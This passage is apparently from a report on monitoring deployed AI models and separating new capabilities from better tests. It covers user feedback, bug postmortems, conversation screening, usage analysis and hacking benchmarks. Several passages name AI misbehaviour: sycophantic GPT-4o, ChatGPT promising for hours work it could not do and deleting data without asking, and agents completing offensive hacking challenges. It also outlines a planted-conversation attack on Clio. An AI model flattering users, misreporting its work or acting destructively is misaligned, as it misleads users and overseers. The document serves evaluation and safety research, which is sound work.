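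After release, user feedback also helped reveal the problem. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account measures how much each change contributed, so the ratings are best seen as one probable cause among several.

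### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three software bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, a decline that the company's own tests had missed. The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made the first bug much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

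The early complaints were hard to notice because few answers were degraded at first. If users complain about 5% of normal answers and 20% of degraded ones, degrading 0.8% of answers raises the overall complaint rate only from 5% to 5.12%, which ordinary daily variation would hide. With 16% degraded, the rate reaches 7.4%.

The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once one of a user's requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had problems for days while others saw nothing wrong. In the example, the complaint rate among the worst-affected users would have been close to 20% from the start. A developer that groups complaints by user, server and software version can find such a fault long before it shows up in the total.

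Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers may read a conversation that the user has not submitted as feedback. When a user submitted a written report, Anthropic learned that something was wrong and its engineers could read the conversation.

Much the same thing happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

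- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. The company later ran a broader set of tests on the instruction to be brief, and one showed a 3% drop. The company credits the fixes to people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

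LeadDev reports that one user, Laurenzo, backed her complaint with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Her data may not represent other users' experience, but an analysis on this scale gives engineers far more to work with than thousands of thumbs-down ratings.

In both years, the software around the model changed while the model stayed the same. Users lost access to some of what the model could do, just as a better scaffold can give them access to more. Anyone who collects feedback should therefore store the product version, settings and date with each report, or it will be hard to tell later whether the model changed or only the software around it.

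### Feedback that users give without being asked

Many users who never press a feedback button still tell the model when it has gone wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, where people were mostly comparing models, and WildChat, where they were using one for everyday tasks. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and nearly all of it was negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without a correction, or asked for something the answer had left out.

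Praise was rare and often came from an unwelcome source. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising a model for answering an improper request, or encouraging it to go further. Training a model to earn more of this praise would be a mistake. But someone monitoring for dangerous capabilities should read it closely, because thanks after a harmful request may mark a case where the model both complied and succeeded. (The user may also be wrong about the success.)

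When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models probably do better, but a developer should still check its own classifier against a sample labelled by people before drawing conclusions from a rise or fall in complaints.

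Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could help improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and then trained two small models on the new answers. The results were mixed. One model, trained on WildChat conversations, scored 6.86 on a set of short questions when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints and 6.38 when it had not. On longer and harder questions, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. The researchers concluded that such feedback helps us understand users but is noisy as training data.

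Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree. They took 1,000 answers that users had criticised in real conversations, leaving out complaints that reflected only personal taste. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer, once with the user's feedback and once without. The researchers repeated the experiment on good answers in which they had planted an error, such as a reversed condition in code.

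| Answers and model | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |

They then had a judge model, which did not see the feedback, choose between the two revisions. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Otherwise it chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. It often favoured improvements in style over corrections of substance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this explains the earlier disappointing results, since Liu and colleagues had also used models to score the answers.

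The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. A judge model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with a person's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. If many of the "fixed" labels are wrong, some of the judge's apparent mistakes in choosing between revisions may have been correct choices. The design of the comparison also favours feedback, because the verdict depended on whether a revision dealt with the user's complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had seen that complaint.

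The planted errors give firmer evidence that feedback helps, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They also allow a rough comparison between a rating and a written report. A full correction raised the large model's success rate by 9.3 points and the small model's by 31.6. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which conveys about as much as a thumbs down, raised them by about a third as much (3.4 and 10.3 points).

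The two papers address different questions and may both be right. A complaint can describe a real fault even if a large set of unsorted complaints makes poor training data. The more important result for monitoring is that judge models were worse at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. A developer that uses a model to screen conversations should therefore give it the user's reactions as well as the answers.

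### Searching for conversations that go badly

OpenAI has built a screening method around users' reactions. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes three steps:

1. Judge models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsens. They read only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.
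2. For each one, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and backs its diagnosis with evidence from the conversation.
3. The judges group similar diagnoses and summarise each group.

User feedback can reveal faults that nobody had planned to look for, including some that would be very hard to detect any other way. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant or suggest a backup, and wrote code that deleted whole rows. The problem became clear only when the user ran the code and complained that the data had gone. In another case, ChatGPT promised for hours to deliver work that it could not do in the background.

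Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The method's value depends heavily on how often the mood worsens, but Sheahan reports neither that rate nor the rate of violations, so the rates below are assumptions.

| | Conversations | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| The user's mood worsens | 5,000 | 200 (4%) |
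| All others | 95,000 | 1,900 (2%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,100 (2.1%) |

Reviewers who read 1,000 of the flagged conversations would find about 40 violations, nearly twice the 21 or so they would find in 1,000 chosen at random. But even if they read all 5,000 flagged conversations, they would find only 200 of the 2,100 violations, or about 10%, because the rest occur in conversations where the user's mood did not worsen.

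More generally, if a share *f* of conversations is flagged and those are *r* times as likely as the rest to contain a violation, then

share of all violations found = *fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*).

If 5% of conversations are flagged (*f* = 0.05) and flagged conversations are twice as likely as unflagged ones to contain a violation (*r* = 2), the flagged conversations contain 0.10 / 1.05, or 9.5%, of all violations. The overall violation rate cancels out, so it doesn't affect this share. With the same *r*, a third of all conversations would have to be flagged to cover half of the violations. A developer can use flagged conversations to discover kinds of fault, but needs a random sample of all conversations to estimate how common they are.

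A worsening mood may also have nothing to do with the model. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user wanted help with a message begging someone for money, and the judge attributed the distress in the message to the user, so it found a possible scam partly by luck. People who are already upset may ask about harder subjects, on which models break more rules, so the doubled rate does not show that the violations caused the distress.

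As a check on the method, the judges compared three OpenAI models using only the text of conversations. Their ratings showed, for example, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, as users and OpenAI had already observed. Newer judges did better than older ones on an expert-labelled test. That test contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does, so its results do not show how many false alarms the method would raise in real use.

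### Usage analysis

Complaints can't show how people use a model when nothing goes wrong. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., December 2024) describes how Anthropic studies this without staff reading users' conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. The system arranges the groups into broad and narrow topics that an analyst can browse. Analysts see only groups with enough different users and conversations, after a model has removed any description that still contains private information.

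Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics were known, it put 94% in the right category. It is useful for monitoring mainly because analysts don't have to know what they are looking for. In October 2024, a new version of Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. Anthropic ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used this ability, looking for risks that its testers had not foreseen. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped the company refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but they do not mention any unexpected capability.

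Such a system is poorly suited to finding rare events. Suppose it discards any group with fewer than 50 conversations, the example cut-off in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). In a sample of a million conversations, a new use would have to occur at least once in every 20,000 to appear as its own group. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum sizes and allows a few authorised staff to trace results to individual accounts. Even then, Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

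Stronger privacy protection makes rare events even harder to see. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that, in the *CLIOPATRA* attack, someone can plant conversations that get past Clio's protections and make it leak details of another user's conversation. One remedy is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that no single protected contribution can change the published result by much. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes one such system, Urania, which Google has used to study requests for AI images. Because the mathematical guarantee applies to everyone, a single conversation in which a model does something remarkable can't stand out in the results.

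Anthropic's regular reports on how people use Claude, the Economic Index, grew out of Clio. The first report used a sample of about a million conversations over seven days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added estimates of how complex each task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded. By June, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations every day, including long sessions with its agents as well as chats, and sorting what Claude produced into more than 30 types.

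These measures can reveal a change that nobody has complained about or praised. For example, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the June data, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A similar shift for a task that testers believed Claude could not do alone would be a good reason to test that task again. It would not prove that Claude had done the task well, because people sometimes delegate work that a model then does badly. Claude also produces the estimates of success, and it may have trouble judging work at the limit of its ability.

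Usage analysis can also show how much a model's results depend on the user's skill. PPC Land reports that, in Anthropic's data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, model and country. Practice may have taught them to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it, leaving only those who were good at it from the start. Either way, a developer that wants to know what its model can do will learn more from experienced users' sessions than from the average session.

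### Looking for new capabilities

Most of this evidence concerns errors and misbehaviour, which is its main limitation. Users have little reason to report a new capability they like, and someone who finds a dangerous use has good reason to keep quiet about it.

Even when a pleased user responds, the developer usually won't notice. Suppose a model does something new and impressive in 100 of a million conversations, and one satisfied user in 100 gives a thumbs up. The developer would receive about 10,000 thumbs up, and about one would be for the new capability. Without a written comment, the developer could not tell it from the rest. Incident forms would not help because no harm has occurred, and Sheahan's method would miss the conversation because the user's mood had improved.

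A capability that many people have found should appear in usage analysis. Analysts can look for new groups of tasks and for a sudden rise in success or autonomy on a familiar one. If the model and the product have not changed, the rise may mean that users have found a better technique or that different people have started using the model.

Public forums are the best place to look for a capability that only a few people have found but are proud of finding. The Code includes monitoring them in its list of methods. Forums matter even more for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer never sees the conversations people have on their own machines. A developer could also offer elicitation bounties alongside its bug bounties, so that people have a reason to report the capabilities they find as well as the faults.

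Feedback forms could ask users to report unexpected abilities. In the prototype that Frik and colleagues tested, the form for positive feedback had no list of reasons. About half of the participants thought a list would help, and they suggested entries such as accuracy, tone and ease of use. A developer could add "It did something I didn't think it could do", with a box for details. Judge models could also search for conversations in which a success surprises the user, with the method OpenAI uses to find conversations in which a user's mood worsens. Both ideas are untested, and many of the surprises would involve abilities that are already common but new to the user. Someone would need to reproduce each reported ability to confirm it.

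Users who want to hide what they have found are the hardest to learn from, because they will not fill in a form, post on a forum or enter a competition. If they use the developer's own service, their conversations may still reveal the capability, but only to investigators who can examine individual accounts. Otherwise someone else has to find it independently, which is a strong reason to give outside evaluators the access promised in Measure 3.5.

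## Confirming a report and separating a new capability from a better test

When someone reports that a model has done something unexpected, the developer or evaluator has to find out whether the model did it, how much help it had, and what made it possible. If the capability comes from a new model, only that model needs a new assessment, but if it comes from a new prompt or scaffold, every model that people could use the same way may be more capable than its old scores suggest.

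### Following up a report

Suppose a user writes that a chatbot has found a serious flaw in a widely used program, a task that the developer's tests had recorded as beyond it. A follow-up has six steps:

1. Save the whole conversation, including files and tool outputs, and record the exact model version, the product's standing instructions, the settings, any stored memory and the date.
2. Run the same prompt again in fresh sessions with memory switched off, perhaps 20 times. Restore every file and machine to its starting state before each run.
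3. Rule out memorised answers and human help. Search for an earlier published solution, try a version of the task with the details changed, and mark each point where the user supplied information or corrected a mistake.
4. Vary the wording, since success may depend on how the user happened to phrase the request.
5. Remove the help piece by piece until the model starts to fail.
6. Try harder on related tasks that the user did not attempt, with better tools, a larger budget and, if possible, fine-tuning.

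A reported capability may be real even if a tester fails to reproduce it. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%, and even 5% would be alarming for a dangerous task. If the saved conversation looks sound, the tester should try more runs and other wordings before dismissing the report.

Memorisation can be hard to rule out. Turtayev and colleagues' agent got nine flags right without solving the exercises, seven of them within one or two turns. The researchers took this as a sign that those seven exercises were easy, but a memorised flag would also come quickly. Testing the model on a changed version of the task usually gives a clearer answer, because a memorised solution will no longer work.

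Testing a reported capability with several wordings can support or undermine the report. Faghih and colleagues found that on about 11% of MMLU questions and 15% of TruthfulQA questions, a typical model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most other wordings. A user's success, or a tester's failure to repeat it, may therefore be due to the particular wording.

The fifth step shows who could use the capability. For the invented report, the results might look like this.

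| What the model receives | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| The faulty function and a description of the flaw | 19 |
| The faulty function alone | 14 |
| The file that contains it | 6 |
| The whole program | 1 |

A security specialist who can guess the right file would succeed within a few attempts. A novice who can only start from the whole program has a 5% chance per run, but 60 runs would raise the chance of at least one success to about 95%, though the novice would still have to recognise it.

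### When a report should lead to action

A confirmed report gives a developer reason for a full reassessment under the EU's Code if it contradicts something the case for the model's safety depends on. The Code does not specify which results meet this condition, but a developer could use rules like these.

| Confirmed result | Response |
|---|---|
| The user supplied the answer, or the model copied a published one | Record the report and close it |
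| The model does a harmless task that testers had recorded as a failure | Retest related tasks and correct the standard test |
| The model does a task that the safety case treats as beyond it, with no more help than the attacker in the misuse scenario would have | Reassess the model fully |
| The best score plus the safety margin reaches the danger threshold, or testers can no longer rule this out | Add safeguards at once, then reassess |
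| The same technique also works on other models | Reassess those models too |

The fourth rule allows developers to act without proof, as several did before releasing models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues name Claude Opus 4, GPT-5's reasoning version and ChatGPT Agent among the models that received extra safeguards on this basis. It would be odd to require stronger evidence after release, when millions of people have access.

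Safeguards added in a hurry can block legitimate users, so the first ones should be narrow, such as switching off one tool or filtering one kind of request while testers finish their work. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't add these safeguards to the copies people have downloaded, but it can warn those at risk, for example by telling a program's maintainers about a flaw.

### Three causes of a higher score

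A score can rise because the model is better, because the method (the prompts, tools and scaffold) is better, or because the tester used more attempts, computing or staff time. The difference between this year's score and last year's often reflects all three.

Take two models and two methods, with the same effort throughout.

| | Old method | New method | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
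| New model | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Gain from the model | 10 points | 15 points | |

Someone who compares last year's published 20% with this year's 60% sees a rise of 40 points. With the old method held fixed, the model accounts for 10 of them, and with the new method held fixed, it accounts for 15. The method accounts for the other 30 or 25. The two answers differ because the new model makes better use of the new method, and the size of that extra benefit is

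60 − 45 − 30 + 20 = 5 points.

These 5 points come from combining the new model with the new method, so any rule for dividing them between the two is arbitrary. Averaging the two answers gives 12.5 points for the model and 27.5 for the method, but publishing all four scores is better. For a user who already has the new method and is deciding whether to upgrade the model, the relevant gain is 15 points.

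The old model with the new method (45%) also beats the new model with the old method (30%). AISI saw the same pattern on SWE-bench, where the newest models in a minimal scaffold historically did not match the best agent from the previous generation. A tester who ran only the new model with the old method would report less capability than users already had with the old model.

Small tests can't separate the causes well. If each score in the table came from 100 independently chosen tasks, the 40-point rise and the model's 10-point gain would each have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the model's gain might be zero. The margin for the 5 extra points would be about 18. Using the same tasks for all four scores narrows these margins, because some tasks are hard for every model and their difficulty cancels out.

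Adding a second level of effort turns four scores into eight. AISI used a larger grid for *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, but did not vary the scaffold. It ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at several computing budgets on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Scores kept rising with the budget, as in AISI's other hacking tests. A reader can compare models at the same budget, or budgets for the same model, and so separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget.

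### Keeping two series of scores

A tester who wants to know both how fast models are improving and what someone could do with them today needs two series of test results. The first keeps the tasks, method and budget fixed, so it shows the trend. The second uses the best method and the largest budget the tester can afford, so it gives the best available estimate of the most the models can do. The tester should not join the two series into one line.

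AISI does something close to this. To track trends in hacking ability, it uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it acknowledges that this artificially lowers success rates. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks scores would probably keep rising beyond that.

Whenever the testing method improves, testers should retest some older models with it. Otherwise the newest model will seem to be a sudden advance, when part of its higher score comes from the better method. Retesting also updates the estimate of what people could do with the older models, many of which are still in use.

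Testing one model on 100 hacking tasks costs about $5,000, so rerunning four older models would cost about $20,000 each time the method improved. Testers can halve this by rerunning only two, the most recent model before the change and the one that the current safety case uses for comparison. They can also do fewer runs per task. Cutting the number of tasks is riskier, because with 30 tasks the difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points, assuming the tasks are independent.

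Developers eventually withdraw old models, and outsiders can't rerun them after that. AISI sometimes tested later versions of models released before 2025 but plotted the results at the original release dates. If those versions had improved, the early scores are too high and progress looks slower than it was. Testers can prepare by running a model with the best current method before it is withdrawn and keeping the full transcripts. If the scoring rule later changes, they can rescore the transcripts without the model.

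Models with published parameters make good permanent references, since anyone can keep a copy. They are also close enough in capability to the leading models to be informative. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performs similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

If the old model becomes unavailable before anyone tries the new method on it, testers have to estimate the missing score. In the example, they would know only the old model's 20% and the new model's 30% and 60%. Adding the new model's 30-point gain from the method to the old model's 20% gives an estimate of 50%, when the true score would have been 45%. The 5-point error is the gain that came from combining the new model with the new method. The error will usually be smaller if testers take the gain from a model more like the missing one, but they should still label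 the result as an estimate.

### RAND's retest of its hacking challenges

RAND, a US research organisation, published two studies in 2026 that a reader could easily mistake for measures of how much models had improved. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

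A retest a month later had very different results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved them all, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts were simple and required no real knowledge of hacking, and people had to step in only when a process hung.

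| | Chatbot advising a person | Claude Code acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder attacks | Not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

Two of the four results are missing, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the models. The retest also replaced volunteers with researchers running an agent. In the trial, half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, which made them less efficient.

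Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. In March 2025, Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first Hack The Box competition, so an agent with a 2025 model might have done much better on RAND's challenges than the volunteers did. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets of challenges were different. Running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on RAND's challenges would have tested this directly, probably at low cost. The other missing result, novices using Opus 4.6 only as a chatbot, would need a new trial with volunteers.

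In the retest, one model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target system, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems that earlier attackers have broken into. At least one result therefore did not come from a fresh start, so its time and cost may be too low.

These gaps matter less to someone deciding on safeguards. Whatever caused the improvement, the retest is good evidence that a person who could install Claude Code in April 2026 could complete these challenges, though it is weak evidence about how fast the models themselves improved.

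### How much better Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. The company said the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in programs and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests.

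Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the two skills separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

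Some of the disagreement arose because people confused two versions of the model. Testers had run some of the comparisons on an early version, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5, but the organisations received a much stronger one. Anyone who had recorded only the name "Mythos Preview" could not have resolved the dispute.

Differences in method are a smaller problem for this result because the index relies on comparisons within each test. When a test changed, Epoch AI treated the results from each version as a separate set. It did this for OpenAI's hacking challenges, which used one set-up for o3 and earlier models and a revised one from GPT-5 onwards. Many of the scores came from developers, so some differences in effort may remain, but the conclusion that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit writing is well supported.

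The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the May figure, about 3.6 times the baseline, could reflect a better model, 3.6 times as much searching, or some of each.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good at finding flaws. However, a test on a program with few flaws left can't reveal much difference between a good tool and an excellent one.

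### Whether smaller models could match it

Several people tried to reproduce Mythos Preview's discoveries with other models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that systems for finding flaws matter more than the models inside them. He writes for AISLE, a company that has its own such system. He gave eight small or inexpensive models the faulty function behind one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, along with some background. All eight found the flaw. A second example was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the full explanation.

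Finding a flaw in a function that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models had very detailed context and hints. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

After a reader suggested a check, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired version of the function, in which they should have found nothing.

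| Model | Correct on the faulty code (of 3) | Correct on the repaired code (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of 18 on the repaired code, so they were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when there was one. If one function in 100 were faulty and these rates held, the models would raise about 66 false alarms for each real flaw. The actual number would probably be lower, since most functions look less suspicious than one that recently had a serious flaw. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes, but three runs are too few to show that it is reliable.

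When someone reports that a model spotted something, it is useful to also test the model on a matching case with nothing to find. Without that case, a model that always answers "yes" looks perfect.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a similar attempt with two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It concludes that the main building blocks were already public, but that making them work reliably was still the hard part. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, both companies leave open the possibility that Mythos Preview is better at writing working exploits. In Fort's tests, the attack code was too long for the space available, and no other model found Mythos Preview's solution of splitting it across 15 requests. Some models suggested alternatives, which Fort did not run.

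These replications therefore do little to weaken Epoch AI's finding about exploits, but they support its doubts about how much the model added to the search for flaws. To settle that question, someone would have to run older models in the same scaffold, with the same budget, on whole programs from before the repairs, and count both the flaws they find and the false alarms.

### Whether outsiders' scaffolds revealed more

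Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured. Neither of the two sources they cite describes an experiment that changed only the scaffold and compared the result with a developer's test of the same model.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was no better at hacking than o3. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that when XBOW put GPT-5 into the agent it sells, replacing a combination of Anthropic and Google models, the success rate on its internal tests rose from 55% to 79%. XBOW kept the agent the same, so this 24-point gain came from changing the model. The result suggests that OpenAI's tests missed an improvement, but XBOW did not run GPT-5 on the same tasks without the agent,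 so the result does not show how much the agent added.

In the second source, Turtayev and colleagues contrast their 95% score on InterCode-CTF with an earlier 29%, but the 29% was Google's result for Gemini 1.0, whereas their agent used OpenAI models. Their comparison of GPT-4o in the old and new agents is much better evidence that a scaffold can reveal more of what a model can do, but the lower GPT-4o score came from their own run of the original agent, not from OpenAI's tests before release.

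Their data also show that a poor method can rank models in the wrong order. With the original agent and ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53 tasks and the newer GPT-4o solved 43. With the improved agent, even the smaller GPT-4o-mini solved 71 in up to five attempts, although a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote its plans. With the original agent, o1-preview solved 49 in a single attempt.

### When a fixed test shows no change

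A fixed test can also miss a real improvement. One reason is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that there is little room for higher scores. Many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens.

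The highest achievable score on a test may be well below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 software flaws and estimates that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore counts 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that exploited 292 flaws would score 33% on the full list but 50% on Epoch AI's scale.

When a score is near the maximum, the number of failures is more informative than the score. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures, but a tester needs thousands of tasks to measure it. The number of steps or the cost per success can also show progress after the score has stopped rising. In XBOW's tests, the median number of steps to a working exploit fell from 24 to 17 with GPT-5.

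Testers should add harder tasks before the old ones are saturated, and run several models on both sets so that they can relate scores on one to scores on the other. For hacking, Sperisen and colleagues think that harder tasks will need defenders who detect the attack and respond. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

A fixed test may also suit older models better than new ones. De Moor and Ziegler found that the first reasoning models did worse in XBOW's agent than ordinary models. DeepSeek R1 once reasoned for many minutes before sending any request to its target website, then wrote an elaborate attack based on wrong guesses. GPT-5 did well partly because it could write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a system and acted on what they found. A scaffold that allowed only one short command at a time would have hidden this advantage.

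When a new model scores no better than the last one, testers should examine its failures and try a second, very different scaffold on a sample of the tasks. If the new model does much better with the second scaffold and the old model does not, the fixed test has missed a real improvement. The testers can then start a new series with the second scaffold, running some older models with both scaffolds so that they can still follow the trend across the change.
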